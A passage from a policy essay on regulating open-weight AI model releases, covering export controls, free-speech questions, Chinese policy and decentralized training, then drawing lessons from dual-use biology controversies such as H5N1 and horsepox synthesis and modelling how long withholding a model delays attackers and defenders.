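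Restricting American developers as well could move the releases abroad. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that penalising open models in the US would give other countries the lead in them. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the government to make safer open-weight models a national priority. If these models were good enough, ordinary users might prefer them to Chinese ones, but attackers would still choose the release with the fewest safeguards.

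### What export controls can reach

Export controls usually restrict what leaves a country, so they work better for chips than for files on a public website. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a forum post critical of the rule, quotes its exemption for any model whose weights are already public. The Commerce Department had concluded that the benefits of open weights "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models". The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the strongest open one, so the release of a stronger open model would have exempted more closed models.

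The exemption gave some developers a reason to publish their weights. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* points out that the rule covered a model trained abroad on American-controlled hardware unless its developer released the weights. A company that found the licences burdensome could avoid them by publishing the model, which would also make it available to the people the rule was meant to keep it from. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply.

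*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes a US government attempt to control hosted models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog notes that it is legally unsettled whether answering a foreigner's prompt counts as an export.

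The department's letter made two models unavailable worldwide, which would have been impossible if their weights had been published. The next day, the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence and promised customers access that no border could interrupt. Lawfare treats this and similar announcements from Rio de Janeiro's city government and the Japanese company Sakana as deliberate replies to the order. Z.ai must have been working on its model for months, so the order probably affected the marketing more than the decision to release. The department later reversed the order.

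Khawam thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The obvious one is the supply of chips, which developers need before a model exists. Limiting chips reduces the number of developers who can make a dangerous release. Remote access can let a company use advanced chips abroad without importing them, and the Commerce Department issued a rule on it on 16 November.

Chip controls probably reduce the number of Chinese developers who can decide whether to release a model, but they probably also make each remaining developer more likely to release. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes China's support for open weights as partly a response to its shortage of computing power. A company without enough chips to serve millions of customers can give its model away and let them run it on their own machines.

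### Whether weights are speech

A federal law requiring a licence to publish model weights would also have to comply with the First Amendment. If publishing weights is speech, such a law is a prior restraint, like the order the government sought against the newspapers that printed the Pentagon Papers. American courts gave source code some protection in disputes over encryption software around the turn of the century, but it is disputed whether weights are similar enough to source code to receive the same protection.

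Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that the First Amendment doesn't generally protect distributing weights, because they mainly serve as instructions for a machine, whereas programmers use source code to express ideas to each other. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) also concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. It suggests that a licensing system could borrow from the way American agencies approve aircraft, drugs and nuclear plants.

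An essay in Lawfare argues the opposite. It reasons that a language model is a model of expressive activity, so the model itself has a claim to be "pure speech". The government would then have to show that any restriction serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. Preventing a biological attack would surely count as compelling, but requiring a licence for every large model might be too broad. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a position between the two. It argues that a chatbot's outputs don't fit the idea of one person communicating with another well, but accepts that some laws about weights could still be unconstitutional.

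In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) regards the question as open and would build speech protections into any licensing law regardless. These could resemble the protections in the Supreme Court's old film censorship cases, which required a censor to decide quickly, prove that the film was unprotected and get prompt review from a court. A regulator could meet such requirements for a few frontier models a year, but not for the hundreds of derivatives that people upload every day.

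The uncertainty also matters abroad. An American president could promise other countries that the United States will restrict dangerous releases, only for a court to strike down the restrictions, because a treaty can't override the Constitution.

### China

China's government has far more power to stop a release, but so far it has mostly chosen not to. On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai to encourage open source. The Atlantic Council sees this as the moment China's lead in open models became explicit state policy. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that this reading is too simple. Xi also called for AI to stay secure and controllable, and ended by urging better measures against loss of control. The phrase about open source goes back to a 2017 plan, written years before the first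 modern language models were released.

Webster infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk, since they could have blocked all three. China benefits considerably from free models, which put Chinese technology into products around the world, bring business to Chinese cloud companies and undercut expensive American rivals. Webster doubts that Beijing will block releases for fear of dissidents using them, because the strongest models need costly hardware and have some political censorship trained in, and anyone trying to reach a large Chinese audience still has to get through identity checks and surveillance.

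Cyberattacks on China are a more plausible trigger. Webster cites a joint American and British government assessment that top Chinese models were well behind in offensive cyber abilities. But Hedlin reports that in July, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that leading open models trailed the best closed ones in this area by only four to seven months. If Beijing is relying on that gap, it has little time to prepare.

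China seems to be preparing to restrict foreign access to its best models. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the Commerce Ministry had met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing such access, possibly by banning public release. Cheung and Wang expect a three-tier system in which developers could release basic models freely, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China.

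On 16 October the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exporting the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls would cover overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, but not foreigners' use of them through apps and websites. The controls would not apply to technology already released as open source, and other open-source exports would get simplified licensing.

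The draft could still give officials a say before a new model's first release. Their influence would depend on which models count as restricted and how simple the simplified licence turns out to be. Consultation closed on 15 November. Limits on the most capable models look likely to be a narrow set of prohibitions, with most releases continuing as before. DeepSeek's withdrawn policy suggests that at least one developer was already considering a similar approach.

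### Countries that use other people's models

Most countries can't train a frontier model, so they have no release to permit or forbid, but other countries' decisions about release still affect them. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, an October article for CNAS, Vivek Chilukuri treats the Chinese draft as a possible turn away from openness and asks what that would mean for AI sovereignty, a country's ability to use AI without depending on another country's goodwill.

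A Chinese restriction could prevent a dangerous release and also cut such a country off from its best alternative to American companies. June's order to Anthropic showed why that alternative is attractive. A ministry that relied on Fable 5 would have lost access that day, but it could have kept using an open model it had already downloaded.

Downloaded weights offer only partial independence, though. A country that wants next year's model still needs someone to publish it. An essay in Lawfare compares China's open models to the subsidised telecoms equipment it once sold abroad, because the weights are of little use without chips, data centres and support, which China can also supply. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* argues that Europe, which hosts 5 or 6 per cent of the world's AI computing, would replace one dependency with another if it swapped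 American services for Chinese weights.

These countries therefore have reasons to want both more releases and safer ones. If only the states with frontier developers negotiated a global agreement, they would probably neglect these countries' interest in more releases.

### Who answers for a network's model

All these laws place duties on a developer or provider, and a permissionless network may not have an obvious one. Covenant-72B is a fairly easy case because Covenant AI developed the model and published it under its own name, so it fits the European definition of a provider. Training the model took 5 × 10²³ operations, which is above the 10²³ that the Commission uses as a rough test for a general-purpose model. Because the weights are open and the model is far below the systemic-risk threshold, Covenant AI's duties would be little more than a copyright policy and a summary of the training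 data.

Under the Commission's guidelines, when a consortium has a model developed, the provider is usually its coordinator, though sometimes it is the consortium itself. The same rule would apply to Pluralis, whose own machines coordinated its training runs. The guidelines don't make clear who the provider would be under the protocol that Avraham and colleagues hope to build, which would have no coordinator.

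California defines a frontier developer as someone who trained a frontier model, or initiated its training, and used more than 10²⁶ operations to do so. A person who started a run on thousands of strangers' machines certainly initiated the training, but a court would have to decide whether that person "used" computing that other people supplied. Each contributor would have supplied far too little to qualify, so if the person who started the run doesn't qualify either, nobody has to publish a safety report.

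In 2023 a federal court in California treated Ooki DAO, a blockchain trading platform run by votes of its token holders, as an unincorporated association and ordered it to pay a penalty. A court could treat a training network the same way and might then hold the people who voted on its decisions liable. Contributors who only rented out chips would be harder to hold liable. But the Ooki case ended in a default judgment because nobody appeared to defend the group, so it is weak evidence of how a contested case would go.

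Export law faces a similar problem. Participants in a run like Covenant-72B's may send updates across borders in every round, before anyone has published the weights. If a government restricted exports of unpublished weights that capable, each exchange might count as an export, and the exporters would be scattered across the world. No current law seems to directly address a large model with many trainers and no coordinator, which is tolerable while such runs are small and backed by companies.

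### Getting the most permissive state to join

States could agree not to allow the release of any model until it passes a shared set of tests. Özcan and colleagues propose that demonstrated safety should determine how openly a developer may release a model, and the Chinese tiers that Cheung and Wang describe have a similar structure. Agreeing on this structure is easier than setting the thresholds. CNAS warns that without reliable ways to measure dangerous capabilities, officials will misjudge some models, and a model that passes a badly set threshold spreads everywhere. Shared tests would also make states more likely to make the same mistakes, so they would need to let several institutions test each model in different ways.

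The state that gains most from permissiveness has the least reason to sign an agreement restricting releases. Suppose that allowing a release is worth 10 units to it, in exports and goodwill, and does 100 units of harm worldwide, 5 of them at home. The state has a net gain of 5 units, so it allows the release, and other countries bear the remaining 95 units of harm.

The permissive state could change its policy if evidence showed that it had underestimated the harm to itself. A government that expected its own country to suffer 15 of those units of harm would refuse the release without any treaty, and China's worry about cyberattacks may be moving it in this direction. Otherwise, other states could pay the permissive state to prevent the release. An offer worth 6 units would leave it slightly better off than allowing the release and would spare the rest of the world a great deal of harm.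 But such payments would also reward governments for threatening releases they never intended to allow.

The United States could offer chips instead of money. Chinese companies could then earn more from hosting models, which would weaken one of their reasons to publish them. The chips would also help them train more capable models, so the offer makes sense only with limits on release that outsiders can check. Buyers have some influence too. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* discusses middle powers aligning their standards for buying AI so that they can pool their purchasing power. If they bought only from developers that met a release standard, permissiveness would be worth less than 10 units to begin with.

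A public release is easy to detect, which should make an agreement simpler to police than a ban on secret weapons research. But punishment comes after the weights are out, so the agreement would have to give other states access to test a model before its release, and rivals may be reluctant to show each other their best work.

So far the two most important states, the United States and China, have agreed on much less. AsiaOne reports that in September 2026 they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for telling each other about incidents. One government could learn through this channel that the other's companies had released something dangerous, but it would have no say in the release.

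## What dual-use biology shows about lone decisions

Governments that learn of a dangerous AI release only after it has happened face a problem familiar to biosecurity experts. Biologists have argued for decades about dual-use research, which could help people prevent disease or cause it, and the argument usually starts after the experiment is over. Several of the best-known cases began with one team acting on its own judgement. Biologists have also tried more ways of restraining such teams than AI developers have, with mixed results.

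There is no public evidence that anyone has used the papers in these cases to cause harm, so the cases are better evidence about how people make such decisions than about how often the decisions end badly.

### Mousepox

In 2001, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mice reported that a genetically modified mousepox virus had killed mice vaccinated against ordinary mousepox. Mousepox doesn't infect people, but it is related to smallpox, which killed about 30 per cent of the people it infected until vaccination eradicated it. Critics feared that someone would try to alter smallpox in a similar way to get past the vaccine.

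*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes the dispute that followed. The Australian government thought publication was the safer choice, mainly because another team might otherwise make the same kind of change to a contagious virus without realising how dangerous it was. Opponents thought knowing how to manipulate such a virus could only do harm. Another group at the same institution thought the result was predictable and said nobody should have attempted the experiment. Some experts later credited the published experiment with showing that a vaccine alone might not be enough, which encouraged work on drugs against smallpox.

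Any laboratory that modified viruses of this family could have found something similar. According to stories at the time, some researchers had got alarming results, thrown away the virus and published nothing. If those stories are true, these researchers were like the nineteen nations that decided against the aerosol programme, because their silence could not stop the next team from publishing. The Australians may still have been right to publish.

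### Bird flu

H5N1 bird flu rarely infected people and did not spread easily between them, but it had killed more than half of those with a confirmed infection. In 2011 two teams, both funded by the US government, separately produced versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, the animals flu researchers most often use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier, of the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, announced his result at a conference in Malta that September and sent a paper to *Science*. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, sent his to *Nature*.

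Few laboratories had the skills and secure facilities for this work, but two of them did it at about the same time. If one team had held back, the result would probably still have become public soon.

Fouchier called his creation "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, and the headlines drew strong objections from biosecurity experts. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, reviewed both papers. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that the board voted unanimously in late 2011 against publishing either in full. The board wanted the journals to print the general conclusions and leave out the details needed to repeat the work.

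The board mainly feared that somebody would make a weapon. Butler and Ledford mention a second fear in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, that more laboratories would start working with the viruses and one of them would have an accident. Both journals held the papers back even though, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* points out, the board had no legal authority over them.

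In January 2012 about 40 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced that they would stop this kind of experiment for 60 days. According to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, the pause lasted a year. It held because the signers were largely the people able to do the work, and because they knew the governments funding their research were deciding what to allow next.

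The restriction on publishing did not last as long. In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization (WHO) in Geneva led 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries to write a letter calling for both papers to be published in full. The two teams also supplied new data and revised their papers. On 30 March the board changed its mind, voting unanimously in favor of publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 in favor of publishing Fouchier's.

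*One Study, Two Paths* gives two reasons for the reversal. The board had come to think the research was less dangerous than it first seemed. It had also found no practical way to keep the details partly secret. Ken Berns, a board member, said there was no good international system for passing them to people who needed them and no agency willing to run one. The Dutch government tried to use export controls, but *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

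This was only partly a case of the unilateralist's curse. Each team had decided for itself to do the experiment, but by the time the papers came out, two journals, an advisory board, an international meeting and two governments had taken part in the decision to publish. They argued and saw new evidence, and some changed their views, much as Bostrom and colleagues recommend. People still dispute whether they reached the right answer.

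They also started too late to have good options. Fouchier had already announced the result, so the remaining choice was between publishing the details and hiding them from health laboratories as well as attackers. Lewis and colleagues describe this as a dilemma in which nature is one of the adversaries. Publishing less makes deliberate misuse harder, but it also makes it harder for laboratories that monitor wild birds to recognise a dangerous natural strain. They add that late attempts to suppress information can backfire, because people learn from a public row which information is worth having.

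American rules became stricter. The government issued a policy on dual-use research the day before the board's reversal and paused funding for some experiments of this kind in 2014. In 2017 it replaced the pause with a special review of proposals that might create a pandemic virus. These rules mostly covered government-funded work.

### Horsepox

The next big controversy was over research in Canada funded by Tonix, a small drug company in New York. In 2016, David Evans, a virologist at the University of Alberta, and his colleague Ryan Noyce made infectious horsepox virus from made-to-order DNA, which cost about $100,000. Horsepox is harmless to people and probably extinct in nature, but it is related to smallpox, and critics feared that the work would make smallpox easier to recreate.

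Evans sat on the WHO committee that oversees smallpox research. He told the committee about the virus in November 2016, in a late addition to the agenda of its annual meeting. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist attending for the first time, called it "a unilateral act" in NPR's *Did Pox Virus Research Put Potential Profits Ahead of Public Safety?* (2018). Evans replied that WHO already knew, because he had declared to a related working group in 2015 that he was discussing such a contract.

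Evans and Noyce had several reasons for the project. Historical and genetic evidence suggested that the first smallpox vaccines might have come from horses, so horsepox might make a safer vaccine than current ones. Better ways of building such viruses could also help with cancer treatments. Evans also wanted to prove that it could be done. He said in Scientific American's *Scientists Re-created an Extinct Virus* (July 2017) that specialists had been telling WHO for years that this was possible.

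Tonix also stood to profit. The US government rewards companies that develop certain medical defences with a voucher for faster review of a drug, and they can sell the voucher, potentially for hundreds of millions of dollars. Evans was a consultant for Tonix but said he would not gain personally from sales of a vaccine.

### One scientist in a hundred

In *Horsepox synthesis*, Lewis (2018) asked whether the synthesis of horsepox was a case of the unilateralist's curse. Lentzos (2018) quotes his main example in *How do we control dangerous biological research?* A hundred scientists each consider in good faith whether making horsepox would benefit humanity, and any of them can go ahead alone. If each had a 1 per cent chance of misjudging the question, and their errors were independent, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them went ahead.

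The real case fits this example imperfectly. Tonix stood to profit, so good faith was not the only motive. Nobody knows how many other laboratories could have done the work and chose not to, and some may never have thought of it. If most of the hundred never considered doing it, their inaction is weak evidence about whether the work was wise.

It's also unclear whether Evans and Tonix would have gone ahead if they had shared what they knew. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had a natural sample of horsepox. NPR reports that Evans traced it in 2014 and that the CDC explained how to request it. Neither he nor Tonix formally requested it before he began the synthesis. Evans worried that a forgotten restriction on the sample, which came from Mongolian horses in 1976, might later prevent Tonix from selling a vaccine. Lentzos writes that the CDC would not have allowed commercial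 use, but a CDC official told NPR that the agency often works with companies.

Tonix's chief executive, Seth Lederman, said that he learned of the sample only in February 2017 and would not have wanted to make the virus artificially if he had known earlier. By then he could also see commercial advantages in the artificial version, so we can't be sure what he would have done. But if his account is right, a conversation between the scientist and his funder might have prevented the controversy.

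### The third journal

Two journals turned the horsepox paper down, and at least one mentioned security concerns. Defense One's *It's Getting Too Easy to Create Dangerous Viruses* (2017) predicted that the paper would probably appear somewhere anyway. PLOS ONE published it in January 2018.

PLOS ONE had a committee for such papers. About half a dozen members discussed this one by email for a couple of weeks and consulted no outside security experts. The committee's chair, Grant McFadden, a poxvirus specialist who knew Evans well, thought the paper added little to published methods. Several outsiders wrote to the journal asking it not to publish, or at least to wait. One committee member saw their letters only a few days before publication and said the letters would not have changed his mind.

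All the members who gave an opinion favoured publication, but scientists from the same field are likely to overlook the same things. A security specialist might also have favoured publication, but would have brought a different view.

Inglesby, one of the letter writers, points out in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* (2018) that a paper refused by many journals can still be published if one accepts it. Suppose each journal independently has a 30 per cent chance of accepting a paper that does more harm than good. The chance that at least one accepts it is 66 per cent if the author tries three journals and 97 per cent if the author tries ten. Inglesby concludes that review should happen before anyone funds or starts the experiment.

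### The authors' defence

Noyce and Evans (2018), in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, accept that their work is dual-use and relevant to smallpox. They argue that talented scientists could have worked out how to do it from published papers, while anyone else would still lack the advanced training, inside knowledge and facilities. They also deny that they evaded oversight. Their university approved the project, lawyers reviewed the relevant legislation, and four Canadian federal agencies evaluated the paper at their request.

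They argue more broadly that attempts to stop technological advances have failed for centuries. They would rather control dangerous products, such as the smallpox virus itself, which is illegal to possess in Canada.

Other experts disagreed about how much difference the paper had made. Thiel (2018), in *Synthetic viruses*, saw no major change in the likelihood that someone would recreate smallpox. Endy told NPR that the paper contained things he would not have known how to do. Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, focused on the benefits and found a weak scientific case for the vaccine and an even weaker business case.

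Noyce and Evans' first argument is a version of the marginal-risk test, and it may well be right about specialists. But it also weakens their own case, because if everyone in the field already knew that the synthesis was possible, proving it had little benefit. Inglesby objects to using such proof as a justification, because people could justify creating almost any new danger to show that the danger exists.

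The approvals help answer the charge that Evans was reckless, but they do less to show that his decision avoided the unilateralist's curse. He followed the rules, but they mostly concerned accidents in and around the laboratory, and the main risk came from what people elsewhere might learn from the paper. According to a WHO report quoted by Inglesby, Evans himself thought that the authorities "may not have fully appreciated the significance" of the work. American policy would not have required a security review either, because horsepox was not on its list of dangerous agents and the policy applied only to research funded by the US government.

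Lentzos would reverse the burden of proof and require scientists, funders and publishers to show that an experiment is safe. That would have stopped the horsepox project, but it might also stop much useful biology, because nobody can prove that a discovery will never help an attacker. Her other proposal, that a wider group should make these decisions together, addresses the curse more directly.

The consequences for Evans were modest. WHO ended his membership of the smallpox committee in 2017 after he declared his relationship with Tonix. He told NPR that criticism didn't particularly bother him and that his colleagues could now go ahead with their own experiments. In January 2020 Tonix announced that it had synthesised vaccinia, another relative of smallpox and the virus used in modern smallpox vaccines. Koblentz (2020), in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose*, noted that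 hardly anyone objected this time. The first synthesis had made the second seem ordinary, much as releasing one AI model's weights makes it easier to justify releasing the next model's.

### A toxin that researchers kept quiet about

Scientists can also be too cautious. In 2013 researchers reported what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralise. They asked to publish without the genetic sequence, so as not to help anyone make the toxin, and the journal agreed.

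Very few groups could then work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, they found that the toxin was less novel than the first team had thought and that an existing antitoxin worked against it. Lewis and colleagues use the case to show that secrecy can keep people from learning how dangerous something is. They also point out that a toxin is hard to distribute widely, so the worst plausible outcome was an act of terrorism, far short of a global catastrophe. The first team's decision to withhold was reasonable on the evidence it had, but it was probably a mistake.

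One team could make this mistake alone because nobody else had the sequence. If a dozen laboratories had found the toxin independently, one of them would probably have published the sequence, and someone would have noticed the error sooner.

### Asilomar

In July 1974, before any of these disputes, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that modified bacteria might spread disease. Bostrom and colleagues report that the moratorium held until February 1975, when scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on guidelines for going ahead.

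Several things made this easier than stopping a release of AI weights would be. The technique was new, and relatively few laboratories could use it. The letter's signatories included leaders of the field who were giving up some of their own most promising experiments, so their colleagues had reason to take the danger seriously. A scientist who ignored the letter would have lost standing among the people who reviewed papers and grants. In the United States, most of these laboratories relied on one funder, the National Institutes of Health, which in 1976 made following its guidelines a condition of funding.

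The moratorium also lasted only about seven months, and scientists could expect to resume most of the work under suitable precautions. A party that disagrees with a pause has less reason to break it if it will end soon.

But Asilomar did not bind everyone. The American guidelines did not legally cover private companies, though many followed them. The organisers left biological weapons off the agenda, and the Soviet Union went on to use genetic engineering in a weapons programme that violated the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. Professional reputation did not restrain the programme's scientists, who worked in secret for a government that wanted the weapons.

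### The editors' statement

In 2003, a group of journal editors agreed to screen papers for dangerous information, partly in response to the mousepox paper and a 2002 paper on making poliovirus from scratch. They said that an editor might sometimes conclude that a paper would do more harm than good, and should then ask for changes or refuse to publish it.

Journals seem to have kept screening papers. The editors who received the H5N1 papers recognised that they needed special review, and PLOS ONE sent the horsepox paper to its committee. But each journal kept the right to decide alone. The statement probably made it less likely that any one editor would overlook the danger in a paper and publish it, but an author could still send a paper refused by one journal to another.

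If journals agreed to respect each other's refusals, the most easily alarmed editor would decide for everyone, much as with a shared removal list for model hosts. A rival might also use a security objection to delay good work. Inglesby's preferred remedy, a national board that advises every journal, would avoid some of these problems, but journals would be more likely to make the same mistakes.

Controlling research at publication works poorly now that researchers can post papers online without a journal. Review by funders happens earlier and is harder to avoid, but it failed to catch the horsepox work because the funder was a company with an interest in the result. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, told Scientific American that governments have more legal control over work they pay for, and that they lose some of that control as dangerous work becomes cheaper.

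### Screening orders for DNA

Scientists can copy a genetic sequence for free, but they need physical DNA to use it, and most laboratories buy that DNA. Many suppliers check orders against the sequences of dangerous pathogens. In *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, Esvelt (2018) thought that thorough screening of all synthetic DNA could prevent the most serious foreseeable misuse of biotechnology by people outside governments.

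Screening was voluntary at the time, and companies making up about 20 per cent of the market did none. As with model hosts, this gap matters more than its size suggests, because someone who means harm will look for a company that doesn't screen.

Esvelt proposed making unscreened DNA unattractive to everybody else. Journals could refuse papers that relied on it, and universities and funders could boycott the companies that sold it. Governments could also pay half the price of screened DNA. He estimated that this would cost about $500 million a year, compared with the roughly $7 billion the United States was spending on biodefence. He also wanted manufacturers to build screening into future machines that let laboratories make their own DNA.

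The US government took a step in this direction in 2024, when it told federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screen. In May 2025, the president ordered officials to revise or replace those rules.

Screening DNA orders does much more to stop malicious buyers than to counter the unilateralist's curse. Evans was a recognised scientist who had his university's approval and was ordering DNA for a virus that does not infect people, so even a strict company would probably have filled his order after some enquiries. Somebody has to review the research plan as well as the order to catch a well-meaning scientist's misjudgement.

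Esvelt did this with his own work. He was one of the researchers who proposed using the gene-editing tool CRISPR to build gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population. Before publishing, they consulted experts from many fields, who agreed that the technology would be hard to misuse because it spreads slowly, is easy to detect, and can be overwritten by a later gene drive. The researchers then published with a call for laboratory safeguards and public discussion. Esvelt suggests that experts could also have helped the horsepox team, for instance by advising it to publish the vaccine results without mentioning that the virus was synthetic.

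That advice would work only if the experts kept the plan confidential. When a project's basic idea is dangerous, Esvelt recommends that a small group review the project privately. He accepts that some ideas may be too dangerous to share publicly in any form.

### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should create mirror life unless new evidence showed that it would be safe. Many biological molecules have a left-handed and a right-handed form, and all known life uses the same form of each basic building block. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. None exists yet, but some scientists had hoped eventually to make one. Immune systems might not recognise it, and neither might the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check, so it could spread widely and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants.

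The scientists expected that building a mirror cell would take at least another decade. They asked funders not to support the goal and invited wider discussion of how to prevent it. Some of them had worked towards mirror cells and gave up that aim.

As of late 2026, there is no public sign that anyone has made a mirror bacterium. The restraint still depends mainly on scientists and funders choosing to respect it. It has not yet faced a serious test, because no laboratory can make such a bacterium today and there is little money to be made from trying.

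Even so, the timing is much better than it was for H5N1 or horsepox, because the people most likely to build mirror life heard the argument against it before they had a result to publish or a product to sell. In the one-of-N model, the warning should lower each decider's estimate of the value of building it, and so the chance that any of them mistakenly decides to build it, though it would not discourage someone who wanted a weapon.

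The hardest question is where the restraint should begin. Individual mirror molecules are useful in research and could make longer-lasting drugs, because the body breaks them down slowly. Banning them would sacrifice those benefits. A ban on only the finished bacterium would let laboratories complete nearly all the preparatory steps, until many were close enough to create it.

### Open models for biology

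Some biologists now have to decide whether to release model weights, as well as whether to publish papers. In February 2025, the Arc Institute in California and its partners released Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from across the living world. It learns patterns in genomes much as a language model learns patterns in text. Scientists can use it to predict whether a mutation is harmful or to propose new sequences, and anyone can download the weights.

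Before training, the developers removed the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, for the same reason that developers filter a language model's training text. Later research found that people with a model's weights could restore some of the abilities such exclusions were meant to prevent, so leaving out data makes misuse harder but does not rule it out.

The exclusion made Evo 2 less useful to scientists studying human viruses for good reasons. It also applied only to Evo 2, so another developer could judge that the benefits to vaccine research outweighed the danger and train a similar model on the excluded data.

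Unlike the output of a chatbot or a coding model, a DNA sequence from Evo 2 has to be physically made before it can do harm, which takes a laboratory, skill and usually a DNA supplier. Society therefore has another chance to prevent harm after the weights are public. Suppliers will have to keep improving their screening, since new designs may look less like the pathogens they already check for.

### What carries over to AI release

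People can easily copy both a scientific paper and a file of weights, and nobody can recall either. But the horsepox paper only described how to do something. DiEuliis and Gronvall (2018), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits*, and Noyce and Evans all stress that such work still takes a lot of skill, which a reader can't get by downloading a paper. Once someone runs a model's weights, the model can do the work itself, and a capable model can also explain what the user doesn't understand. An equally open release of weights is therefore likely to give more people a capability, and sooner.

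Only a few laboratories could do the H5N1 experiments. Similarly, only a few companies can train a frontier model, so a pause among the leading AI developers is at least conceivable. But after publication, only other well-equipped laboratories could build on the virus research, whereas thousands of people can modify a released model, too many to bring together at a conference like Asilomar.

AI developers also lack the common funder that helped make restraint work in biology. The US government had paid for both H5N1 projects and could threaten to stop paying. Frontier developers depend on investors and customers, many of whom want faster releases. In this respect they are closer to Tonix than to Fouchier or Kawaoka. Concern for professional reputation also both encourages and discourages release, because a developer that publishes the weights of a strong model wins admirers as well as critics.

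Computer chips are the nearest equivalent to synthetic DNA, but chip controls work mainly at an earlier stage, by limiting who can train a frontier model. An attacker needs physical DNA for each new attempt to make a virus, so a supplier can intervene long after the dangerous information has spread. Once a model's weights are public, a cyberattacker may not need any physical supplies that someone could restrict. DNA screening still helps against a biological attack planned with AI, whichever model the attacker used.

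Withholding is in one respect easier to do well in AI than in biology. The advisory board gave up on redacting the H5N1 papers partly because nobody would run a system for sharing the details with selected laboratories. An AI developer can set up such a system itself by hosting the model and giving security researchers or hospitals more access than ordinary users. Many defenders could then benefit without anyone publishing the weights.

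But hosting doesn't serve everyone who has a good use for a model, and far more people have one than there were flu laboratories that needed the H5N1 details. The horsepox vaccine was a distant and doubtful benefit, whereas people use open models every day. A presumption against publishing that makes sense for a method of recreating an extinct virus would be far too strict for most AI models. It becomes more reasonable as a model's abilities approach the danger of such biological research.

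Inglesby and Esvelt's advice to review risky work before it starts applies particularly well to AI. A developer that asks outsiders about a training run in advance can still change the data, plan for hosted access or drop the project, and it has not yet spent money it needs to recover. Like a licensing law, though, advance review could work for a few frontier runs a year but not for everyone who fine-tunes a downloaded model.

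## When one developer's restraint changes the outcome

A developer that keeps a model's weights private after outsiders warn that the model is dangerous may still doubt that this achieves much. If a rival publishes an equally capable model next month, attackers will have the capability anyway, and the careful developer will have given up users and prestige for very little. Hedlin makes the same argument about American open-weight models, saying that Chinese ones would replace them.

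The objection may well be right about the eventual outcome, but it leaves out how long that outcome takes to arrive. A year's delay might give maintainers time to fix the software flaws that a model can find, while a week's delay probably wouldn't. Some people would also wait much longer than others.

The objection can also be self-fulfilling. If a dozen developers all believe it, each may publish because it expects the others to, even if all of them would prefer that nobody did.

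### Who waits for a substitute

Commey models these waits mathematically. If a developer withholds a model, capable attackers and defenders look for a substitute. They might use a rival's open release, buy hosted access through a middleman, or train a copy on the model's outputs. Attackers might also steal the weights. Commey assumes that the chance of finding a substitute in a given month stays the same however long the search has lasted. If a group finds substitutes at a rate of λ per year, its average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance that it still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt).

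In Commey's baseline, λ is 0.95 for capable attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so they wait about 1.05 and 1.43 years on average. After a year of withholding, an attacker has a 61 per cent chance of having a substitute and a defender has a 50 per cent chance. An immediate release would have raised both to 100 per cent. The capability that release adds at one year is therefore:

- for capable attackers, e^(−0.95) ≈ 0.39
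- for defenders, e^(−0.70) ≈ 0.50

These amounts shrink as time passes, because more people would have found a substitute without the release.

| Time since the decision | Added for capable attackers | Added for defenders |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 1 year | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| 2 years | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 3 years | 0.06 | 0.12 |

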